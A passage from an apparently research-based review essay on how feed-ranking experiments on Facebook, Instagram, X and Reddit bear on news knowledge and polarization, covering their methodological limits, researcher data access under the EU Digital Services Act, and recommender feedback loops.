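The four views differ on several questions that evidence could settle. Critics of engagement ranking and defenders of the limited-effects view disagree about whether feeds change what people believe, and whether recommendations create demand for extreme material or respond to existing demand. Williams's case requires AI answers to be accurate, at least compared with what people would otherwise read, and conversations with AI to move beliefs toward the truth. Brady and Finkel instead expect flattery to entrench what users already think. Even accurate answers could deplete shared knowledge in the long run if chatbots take readers and income from the newsrooms and reference works they draw on. It is also disputed whether feeds and AI tools weaken people's attention, which would leave them knowing less about public affairs even if everything they read were true.

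## What field experiments on feeds have found

Researchers can test whether feeds change what people believe by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing them with users whose feeds stay the same. Several teams have done this with thousands of people at a time. Most set out to study polarization and political opinions, and only some also gave participants a news quiz, so most of the best-known results are not about knowledge.

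### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed how the feed selected posts, each for three months.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left others with the ranked one. The team's announcement of its results, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), reports that on Facebook the chronological feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the average feed to about 4.4%. Political content rose by 15.2%, and uncivil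 posts fell by 43%, from 3.2% of the feed to about 1.8%. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22.1% from a base of 1.3%, and incivility did not fall.

Facebook's ranker was therefore showing people less from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed would have, but more incivility. The incivility finding fits the critics' view that ranking favours hostile posts, while the finding on untrustworthy sources counts against the view that ranking by engagement must also favour unreliable posts. However, Meta had emergency measures against falsehoods in place at the time, and its ranker may have shown more from untrustworthy sources in other years.

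People with the chronological feed also used the platforms less. Participants were already heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked group. If they also saw a fifth fewer posts, the number of untrustworthy posts each person saw on Facebook rose by about a third, not two-thirds.

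This experiment did measure knowledge. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the researchers had predicted that people with chronological feeds would know less about the campaign and remember less of the recent news. They found no significant difference in either, and no significant change in issue or affective polarization.

The same lead researchers also removed reshares from some users' Facebook feeds. Reshares are posts that a friend, group or page passes on from someone else, and many people blame them for making falsehoods go viral. Removing them cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also cut political news by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Guess explained in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics announcement that reshares contain even more content from trustworthy sources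 than from untrustworthy ones, so participants saw less of both.

The researchers had predicted this loss of knowledge, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. But Iyer reports the loss as an average for the participants, and it is less certain for Facebook users in general, whom the researchers represent by weighting some participants more than others. Knowledge of the election itself also did not clearly change. Without reshares, people seem to have missed some of what happened, but they did not become noticeably better or worse at judging the accuracy of the factual claims they were asked about. Polarization also stayed the same.

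The remaining experiment tested concerns about echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of US adults' Facebook feeds came from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from such sources and 14.7% from sources on the opposing side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side. Most of this content was not political, since news and politics each made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

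The researchers then ranked every post from a like-minded source lower, whatever its subject, in the feeds of half of 23,377 users. The table shows the average make-up of each group's feed.

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Repeat publishers of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

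The last row overlaps with the others. Its figure is much lower than the 2.6% in the chronological experiment, presumably because the two teams defined such sources differently.

People in the altered group saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day. They reacted to the remaining ones at a higher rate than before, which suggests that they missed the others. Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, how extreme people's views were and belief in false claims, showed no detectable change. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. The study therefore provides evidence about the accuracy of some beliefs, but its main outcomes did not include a test of news knowledge.

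Researchers on the project also tried removing or reducing particular kinds of content. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political ads for the six weeks before the election. The researchers found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization or turnout. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also found no detectable effect on beliefs when they reduced how much people saw from untrustworthy sources.

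### Turning X's ranking on and off

All these experiments took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues tested both adding and removing the ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Assignment to the ranked feed turned the algorithm on for these users, while assignment to the chronological feed turned it off for the rest.

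Turning on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. These figures cover the 1,206 users who started with the chronological feed, except for the last row, which covers only the 556 of them whose followed accounts the researchers could check.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that match Republicans', such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% |
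| Called criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

People who switched to the ranked feed scored 0.12 s.d. more conservative on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. The margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the shift could be quite small. It appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The group that turned it off was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt toward each party.

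To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The ranked feed contained a larger share of posts by political activists, 27.3% against 21.5%, and of conservative posts, 17.1% against 14.6%. The share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher, though they were still almost twice as common as conservative posts in this Democratic-leaning sample. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed, against 26.7% of the other.

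The researchers think the effect then persisted through the accounts that people followed:

1. The ranked feed shows a user posts by conservative activists whom the user does not yet follow.
2. Some users follow those activists.
3. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so the activists' posts keep appearing after the user turns ranking off.

This would explain why turning ranking off changes so little. By the time users do so, years of ranking have already influenced whom they follow. The data fit this explanation. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, people who had begun on the chronological one followed more conservative activists. Conservative accounts' share of the posts their chronological feeds would have shown them was also nine percentage points higher. Those who turned ranking off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

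Other explanations remain possible. People who choose a chronological feed are slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than those who keep the default. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups might also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. Only a few people in the experiment followed a new conservative account, so the accounts people followed may explain part of the effect, and the posts themselves may explain the rest.

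None of these outcomes measures knowledge. Someone who comes to care more about immigration, or who thinks a prosecution is unfair, is not necessarily less well informed. The finding most relevant to knowledge is that the ranked feed contained fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. On Facebook, people who lost more than half their political news knew less afterwards. X's ranker may well have had a similar effect, but nobody knows, because the researchers did not give participants a news quiz.

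### Re-ranking by what posts contain

Browser extensions let researchers test feeds other than the platform's own or a chronological one, because they can rearrange posts before the user sees them. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used one on X during the 2024 presidential campaign and reported the results in *Science* in 2025. They moved posts that expressed hostility to the opposing party or anti-democratic attitudes up some people's feeds and down other people's. After ten days, this had shifted feelings toward the opposing party by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The result is about affective polarization, and it is unclear whether anyone's beliefs became more or less accurate.

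Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several alternatives at once and for much longer. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 US users, who were randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' normal ranking. The algorithms were:

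- Uprank Bridging, which moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
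- Add News, which inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views, on topics the user was already reading about.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 s.d. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-term growth in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Only two algorithms, Add News and the one that moved toxic posts down, had a statistically significant effect individually.

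The experiment also tested the assumption that a healthier feed reduces the time people spend on a platform. Compared with the companies' own rankings, people spent slightly less time on Facebook (0.37 minutes a day) and Reddit (0.2 minutes), but slightly more on X (0.32 minutes). Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Perhaps they found the news upsetting, or missed the posts that the algorithms had replaced.

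None of the five algorithms improved knowledge of the news. In each survey, participants saw five headlines about recent political events, two of which the researchers had altered to be false, and said which events had happened. Even people assigned to Add News, which the researchers had designed to make people better informed, did no better than anyone else. Stray and colleagues call this surprising.

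This result is less surprising because the treatment may have changed little of what people saw overall, and the test was coarse. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, and news made up at most about 15% of the altered feed. A test with five headlines can distinguish people who follow the news from people who don't, but it will often miss a small gain. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey. If response rates were the same in every group, about 575 of them had Add News and 1,090 had normal feeds, and chance alone could produce a gap of 0.1 s.d. between groups of that size. The researchers also had an earlier survey, which helps detect smaller differences, but an improvement of a few hundredths of an s.d. could still have gone unnoticed.

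### Leaving Facebook altogether

In deactivation experiments, researchers test the effect of a whole platform by paying some people to leave it for a while. In an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues during the 2018 US midterm campaign, people who gave up Facebook for a month became happier and less polarized but knew less about the news. In a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, held around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, people who left Facebook also became happier and knew less about the news, but they came to feel colder toward other ethnic groups.

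Allcott and his fellow economist Matthew Gentzkow then led a much larger test as part of the Meta project. Iyer reports that it included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge, which combined measures that may have moved in opposite directions. In secondary analyses, people who left knew less about general news but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online. This is the main, though tentative, sign in these studies that using Facebook can leave people both better informed and more misled.

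*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) separates true news from false more clearly. In April 2022, the researchers recruited 2,246 French voters who were willing to leave Facebook for €80, and asked half of them to stay off it until the presidential election ended about three weeks later. All participants then judged 12 headlines, six true and six invented. Half of the headlines were about politics and half about subjects such as sport and entertainment.

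People who left Facebook scored 0.07 standard deviations lower than others on political news, but just as well on sport and entertainment. Most of the loss came from failing to recognise true political stories. Belief in false ones stayed the same, so the ability to tell true from false fell slightly. Polarization over parties, ideologies and people with an immigrant background did not change.

Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that Facebook informs people who don't look for news, because their friends post about it. People who left Facebook reported spending less time on political news of any kind, so they apparently did not replace the news they had lost. The researchers sent some of these people short messages advising them, for example, to check information against several sources. Halfway through the experiment, this group knew more about politics than people who stayed on Facebook, but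 by the end it knew less.

The French figures are intention-to-treat effects, so the effects of actually leaving may be somewhat larger. Only 35–38% of the people assigned to leave said they had not looked at their Facebook feed at all, though most of the rest reported looking no more than once a day, and some may have misread the question.

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their results with those of earlier deactivation experiments and estimated that leaving Facebook lowers political knowledge by 0.09 standard deviations and has no effect on polarization. The effect on knowledge is small, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile, but it counts against the claim that Facebook makes its users ignorant. The estimate applies to people who would leave for a modest payment and who mostly expected to return. They had little reason to find another source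 of news, whereas someone leaving for good might look for one.

In a 2025 experiment, Sacha Altay, Emma Hoes and Magdalena Wojcieszak added news to people's feeds instead of taking Facebook away. They asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. Some followed news accounts, and the rest followed accounts about subjects such as cooking or films. Those who followed news accounts learned more about current affairs, became better at telling true stories from false ones, and came to trust the news more.

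### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main experiments by what the researchers changed.

| Change | Where and when | Length | News knowledge | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reshares removed | Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Lower among participants | No clear change |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | No quiz among main outcomes; belief in false claims unchanged | No clear change |
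| Political ads removed | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Ranking turned on | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Not measured | 0.12 s.d. more conservative; polarization unchanged |
| Ranking turned off | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Not measured | No clear change |
| Hostile posts moved up or down | X, 2024 | 10 days | No result reported | Feelings toward the other party moved by about 2 degrees |
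| Five new ranking algorithms | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | 6 months | No clear change | Polarization down 0.03 s.d. |
| Facebook deactivated | US, Bosnia and France, 2018–2022 | 1 to 6 weeks | Lower by 0.09 s.d. when pooled | Polarization unchanged when pooled |
| News accounts followed | Instagram and WhatsApp, published 2025 | 2 weeks | Higher | More trust in news |

The results from Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues, on Facebook, and Gauthier and colleagues, on X, both found that switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one did not change their political attitudes. The conservative shift on X appeared only when people switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one, which the Meta project did not test. The project might have found a shift on Facebook too if it had recruited people who had never used a ranked feed,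 but there were probably few of them by 2020.

The platforms also differ a great deal. About half the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political, compared with 13.5% of the feed in the Facebook experiment. The comparison is rough because the researchers classified posts differently and the X participants had to be fairly active users, but a gap that wide is probably real. A ranker has more opportunity to change political views when more of the posts it ranks are political. X's ranker also favoured conservative content in 2023. A ranker that promoted both sides equally could influence just as many people without changing the average view.

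Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked. Feelings about the two parties are long-standing, and switching X's ranking on or off did not change them. Opinions about a current war or court case are newer and seem to change more easily. Party feelings did change when researchers re-ranked posts by their hostility, which chronological order and a cut in like-minded sources don't target directly. But the effect was small. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.03 s.d., and Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 s.d. or more, so both results could be right.

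People knew less when they lost much of their news, either because reshares disappeared from their feeds or because they left Facebook. They knew more when they followed news accounts. Changing the order of posts on Facebook and Instagram had no clear effect on knowledge, but it also changed the amount of political content much less. This suggests that people's knowledge depends more on how much news reaches them than on how a feed ranks it, except where the ranking itself removes much of the news, as it did on X.

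Add News is the exception because it showed people more news without any measurable gain. The European participants chose to follow news accounts and received notifications from them, whereas Stray and colleagues inserted stories into people's feeds, where they were easy to scroll past. Either the delivery method or the weak test could explain the difference. Researchers could find out which by giving both kinds of reader the same stories and then a longer quiz.

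## What these experiments can and cannot show

When researchers randomly assign users to different feeds, any resulting difference between the groups should come from the difference in feeds. That result may still be a poor guide to how feeds affect the public. The platform may have been running an unusual version of its algorithm during the study, and the few thousand people with altered feeds share the platform with millions whose feeds stay the same. Most of these problems make effects look smaller than they are, but some make them look larger.

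### Facebook's emergency measures

Guess and colleagues ran their chronological-feed experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, intended to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the ranked feed that served as the comparison, and that the published study did not report them.

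They estimated the size of the problem from another Meta dataset, which counts views of widely shared links. From the election until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This is the same difference as the 68.8% increase reported earlier, which used the ranked feed as the baseline. The emergency measures could therefore account for much of the difference between the feeds.

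The measures probably don't account for the whole gap between the two feeds. Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the ranked feed. If the measures cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 3.4% without them, still below the chronological feed's 4.4%. The measures would have had to cut it by 41% to explain the whole gap. Their effect may have been larger than 24%, because false claims about the election probably surged after the vote, or smaller, because the period of lower exposure covers only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues counted outlets that a rating site had marked down for accuracy, while the original study counted accounts with at least two strikes for misinformation.

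Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat covers the objection in principle, but readers could not learn from it that Meta had changed the system partway through the study. The results still hold, but only for Facebook's ranker as it ran in late 2020. Meta's changes are a less likely explanation for the lack of any clear effect on knowledge or attitudes, because they made the two feeds differ more in untrustworthy content.

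Ordinary updates cause the same difficulty. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), the ranker made news less visible in the years after the experiment. People seem to know less when they lose much of their news, so a chronological feed might compare better with the ranked feed today than it did in 2020. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers usually register their plans before an experiment, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it and change it back afterwards.

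### Effects that outlast the feed

Most participants in these experiments had used ranked feeds for years. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare the experiments to testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly change, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. This is an example of hysteresis, in which removing a cause does not simply undo its effect.

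Suppose years on a ranked feed have shifted someone's opinions by 0.3 s.d., and half of any shift fades with each year away from the feed. A seven-week break would reverse about 9% of the shift (less than 0.03 s.d.), and a three-month break about 16% (0.05 s.d.). Most of the experiments would have missed either change, even though the feed's total effect was large.

The results from X fit this pattern. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people new to the ranked feed had an unfavourable view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along and 40.2% of those who had turned ranking off. Newcomers and long-standing users had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. But the figures suggest that the effect builds up within weeks and lasts after ranking is turned off.

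Gauthier and colleagues think persistence may also explain why leaving a platform sometimes has political effects when switching to a chronological feed does not, since people who leave also lose the accounts they follow. The evidence that leaving has political effects is mixed. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization, but deactivation experiments taken together show no such effect. In the 2020 experiment, people who left reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

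Deactivation experiments can miss a feed's benefits as well as its harms if the effects last after people stop using it. For example, people keep what they learned from the feed. This matters less for quizzes about recent news, because nobody could have learned about last week's events before the experiment began. That may be one reason why these experiments detect changes in news knowledge more readily than changes in long-held opinions.

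A short experiment can get even the direction of a long-term effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who become irritable and gain weight in the first two weeks after quitting. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that smoking is good for them. People who leave Facebook could also end up better informed once they find another source of news, but none of the deactivation experiments lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

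### When only a few people's feeds change

Clementson objects that such experiments miss changes in what people post. They also miss changes in what friends and news organisations do, because both carry on as before when researchers change a few thousand feeds. The experiments therefore leave out equilibrium effects, which appear only when a whole platform or society changes and people respond to one another.

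When both groups use the same platform, they can influence each other's results. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranked feed and passed on. This makes the two conditions more alike than two separate platforms would be, so the measured effect is usually too small.

An earlier experiment on Facebook shows how much researchers can miss by looking only at the people they treat. Users could tell others that they had voted and see how many people had done the same. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the users' friends. Measuring only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

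They suspect that this problem also helps explain why re-ranking hostile posts on X changed people's feelings about political parties more than the Facebook experiments did. The browser extension acted on the posts themselves, so it mattered less which algorithm had supplied a participant's friends. This is plausible, but X is also a much more political platform than Facebook.

Experiments that leave out other people's responses can also exaggerate harm. Hardly anyone will rebut a false rumour shown to a few thousand participants, but if millions see it, journalists and rival politicians will respond, and some of those who believed it will change their minds. Similarly, people who leave Facebook for an experiment may lose more knowledge than they would if everyone left, since friends would then find other ways to pass on news and newspapers would have more reason to attract readers directly.

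Remedies can look more effective in a small test for the same reason. Publishers won't notice if a few thousand people stop seeing their false stories, but they may open new accounts if a whole platform hides them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think estimates of how well measures against misinformation work are probably too high.

Overall, they expect the biases in feed experiments to run mostly toward zero, and they argue that many null results may not mean that feeds are harmless. This is a good reason not to treat those results as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of harm, because an experiment biased toward zero will also find no effect when none exists. The objection is also weaker for news knowledge than for polarization. Polarization is a relationship between groups, so a study of separate individuals can easily miss how it develops. Individual experiments measure what a person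 knows about the news fairly well, at least for people who change their feeds while everyone else keeps theirs the same.

### How small an effect an experiment can detect

For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a useful rule is:

smallest reliably detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) s.d.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for an 80% chance of a significant result.

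On X, the comparison among users who started with the chronological feed had groups of 580 and 626 people, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or larger. The comparison among users who started with the ranked feed had groups of 1,841 and 1,918, which lowers that threshold to about 0.09. Either comparison would usually have missed the average effect of 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found on polarization.

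Researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for what they knew about participants beforehand. Party membership, for example, predicts much of how someone will answer questions about Trump, and adjusting for it removes that variation. If baseline information (the covariates) predicts a fraction R² of the variation in the outcome, the smallest detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − R²). The margin of error that Gauthier and colleagues report for their overall index of opinions implies an R² of roughly 0.45, which lowers the smallest detectable effect for the smaller groups from 0.16 to 0.12.

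The estimated effect of turning ranking on was also 0.12, so the experiment was only just large enough to detect it reliably. Significant estimates near this limit tend to be larger than the true effect. With this experiment's precision, an estimate had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.06, that would happen less than a third of the time, and the average significant estimate would be about 0.11, nearly twice the true effect. The shift on X could therefore easily be half as large as reported, and a larger replication would probably find a smaller effect.

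Another common mistake is to conclude that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant. Engagement rose by 0.14 s.d. when ranking was turned on, which was significant, and fell by about 0.06 s.d. when it was turned off, which was not. The effects differ in size by about 0.09 s.d., but the margin of error runs from −0.04 to 0.21, so they could be equal.

The results for political opinions do pass this test. If turning ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, opinions would have moved by −0.12 s.d. The estimate was +0.02, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal is very unlikely. The gap between the estimate and a full reversal is 0.14, with a margin of error from about 0.05 to 0.24 when the uncertainty in both effects is included. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although unmeasured differences between the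 two groups could still explain it.

### What the surveys measure, and who answers them

How much an experiment changes people's feeds depends on what the researchers count as misinformation. If they remove only accounts with repeated strikes, a null result is weak evidence about the effects of the misleading material that stays in both groups' feeds.

Survey answers can also differ from beliefs. A partisan may say that crime has risen under the other party because it feels loyal, even if he suspects it is false. If he would give that answer whatever his feed showed him, the survey will miss any change in his beliefs. But if a hostile feed makes him more eager to defend his party, his answers may change while his beliefs stay the same, and the survey will overstate the harm. Paying participants for correct answers gives them a reason to say what they think. Asking about events with no obvious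 party line also helps.

Volunteers differ from other users, which can also bias results in either direction. In the X experiment, two-thirds of participants used the platform daily, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on people who use it less. However, 46% were Democrats and only 21% Republicans. Since Democrats' opinions hardly moved, a sample with more Republicans might have shown a larger average effect. People who most enjoy conspiracy theories may also be less willing to let academics alter their feeds, so studies that miss them could underestimate harm.

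Most of the research is also about the United States, where many people have firm loyalties to one of two parties. A feed might change opinions more easily in a country with newer parties. In the Bosnia experiment, leaving Facebook made people colder toward other ethnic groups, which is a reason not to assume that American results apply elsewhere.

### Who decides what researchers can study

Meta's cooperation made the 2020 experiments much larger than anything researchers could have done alone. It also let Meta decide whether they took place. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, described the arrangement as "independence by permission" in the title of a 2023 article in *Science*. Meta did not run a similar project for the next presidential election, and US Senator Edward Markey criticised that decision in a letter to the company.

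Researchers who work without a platform's permission have other problems. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had kept to their assigned feed, and could afford only a fairly small sample. Outside researchers have also lost data they once used. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later. In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

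European law now gives researchers a right to some of this information. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with approved researchers who study risks to society. Steve Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a legal overview, notes that these risks include harm to civic discourse and elections, and that breaking the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, so the duty now covers a major source of AI answers.

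In practice, access is still developing. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Slovenia's regulator scheduled a session for 2 December to introduce researchers to the rules, according to Hunsky (2026) in *AKOS*. What companies have to hand over is also disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the law never defines "data", which lets platforms offer ready-made, aggregated figures when researchers need more detail. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes Article 40 as helpful but "not a perfect solution".

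Better data would help researchers detect changes like Meta's emergency measures, but the right to data under Article 40 does not oblige a company to give randomly chosen users a different feed. Another part of the Act may be more useful for experiments. It requires very large platforms to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Researchers could pay Europeans to switch between this feed and the usual one without asking the company, as Gauthier and colleagues did in the United States, though they would still be changing feeds one user at a time.

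### An experiment that would answer the main objections

A better experiment would begin with people opening new accounts, before any ranking algorithm had influenced whom they follow. Some would get a ranked feed from the first day and others a chronological one. The researchers would track them for at least a year, then switch some people in each group to the other feed to see which effects last.

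The researchers would assign whole communities to each feed, including the people who write most of the posts, to capture how people respond to one another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that platforms have long tested their products on connected groups of users, and that academics have run a similar experiment on Reddit communities. New accounts don't yet belong to communities, so the researchers might need to recruit groups who already know each other, such as students starting at the same college.

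Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.05 s.d. takes about 6,300 people in each group if researchers assign them individually. Assigning whole communities takes more people, because members of the same community tend to resemble one another and each additional member provides less information. With communities of 100 people, and 5% of the variation in the outcome lying between communities, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six, to roughly 37,000 people, or 370 communities, in each group. Good baseline surveys could reduce this considerably.

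Separating the communities would also make their feeds worse. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) models tests in which viewers see only posts by creators in their own section of the platform. The ranker has fewer posts to choose from, so engagement falls even if the ranking rules stay the same. The researchers would therefore need to isolate both groups in sections of equal size, so that this loss affects them equally.

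Participants would take a long quiz on recent events, rate true and false claims in return for small payments, and estimate what their political opponents believe. The platform would give an outside body a dated record of every change to its ranking. Running the study in several countries would show how far the results depend on American politics.

Even then, both groups would watch the same television and hear from the same politicians, so the experiment could not measure how ranking affects television or politicians. To measure that, researchers would have to study cases in which whole populations gained or lost a platform at different times, such as Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges, which others have used to study mental health. These comparisons can mislead because a platform may arrive first in places that already differ from the rest. Experiments have different weaknesses,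 so agreement between the two kinds of study would be more convincing than either alone.

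## Whether recommendations create demand for extreme content or follow it

The experiments on feeds compared rankings over weeks or months. An older criticism of recommenders describes a slower process, in which recommendations narrow what people see and gradually lead some of them to views they would never have looked for. If that happens, recommenders have helped create the small audience that consumes most extreme material. Otherwise, that audience already wanted such material, and better recommendations would do little to shrink it.

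### Bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2001 that the internet would let people with similar views associate only with one another. Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser blamed personalisation for creating a "filter bubble", in which software works out what a user agrees with and shows more of it, so the user's ideas go unchallenged. Researchers often use Pariser's term and Sunstein's "echo chamber" interchangeably, as Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*.

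In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a stronger claim, writing that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She described YouTube recommending white supremacist rants after videos of Trump rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. Researchers call this a rabbit hole. As in a filter bubble, the recommendations stay on the viewer's side, but they also become more extreme with each step.

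The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates two conditions that these debates tend to merge. People in what he calls an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices. People in an echo chamber may hear them all the time, but their group has taught them not to trust outsiders. A platform could reach people in a bubble by showing them a good article from outside. People in an echo chamber might dismiss the same article as another lie unless they first had some reason to trust the source. In a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, some Twitter users became more polarized after following a bot that shared opposing political messages. Distrust of outsiders is one possible reason, though the experiment does not establish it.

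### How a slight preference grows

A recommender learns from clicks on items it selected. A click on one kind of video raises the predicted score of similar videos, so the recommender shows the user more of them, which gives the user more chances to click on them.

Suppose a man clicks on 12% of the angry political videos he sees and 10% of the calm ones. On the first day, the recommender shows him equal numbers of each. On each later day, it divides his feed in proportion to the clicks each kind received the day before. The ratio of angry to calm videos grows by a fifth every day. The table shows the share of angry videos in his feed, with and without something to slow this growth.

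| | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 11 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows the loop | 50% | 71% | 86% | 97% |
| Exploration | 50% | 62% | 65% | 66% |
| Satiation | 50% | 64% | 68% | 70% |

With exploration, the recommender splits a fifth of the feed evenly between the two kinds, whatever he clicked on before. With satiation, he gets tired of angry videos, and his click rate on them falls by one percentage point for every ten points their share rises above half. At 70% he clicks on both kinds equally often, so the share of angry videos stops growing.

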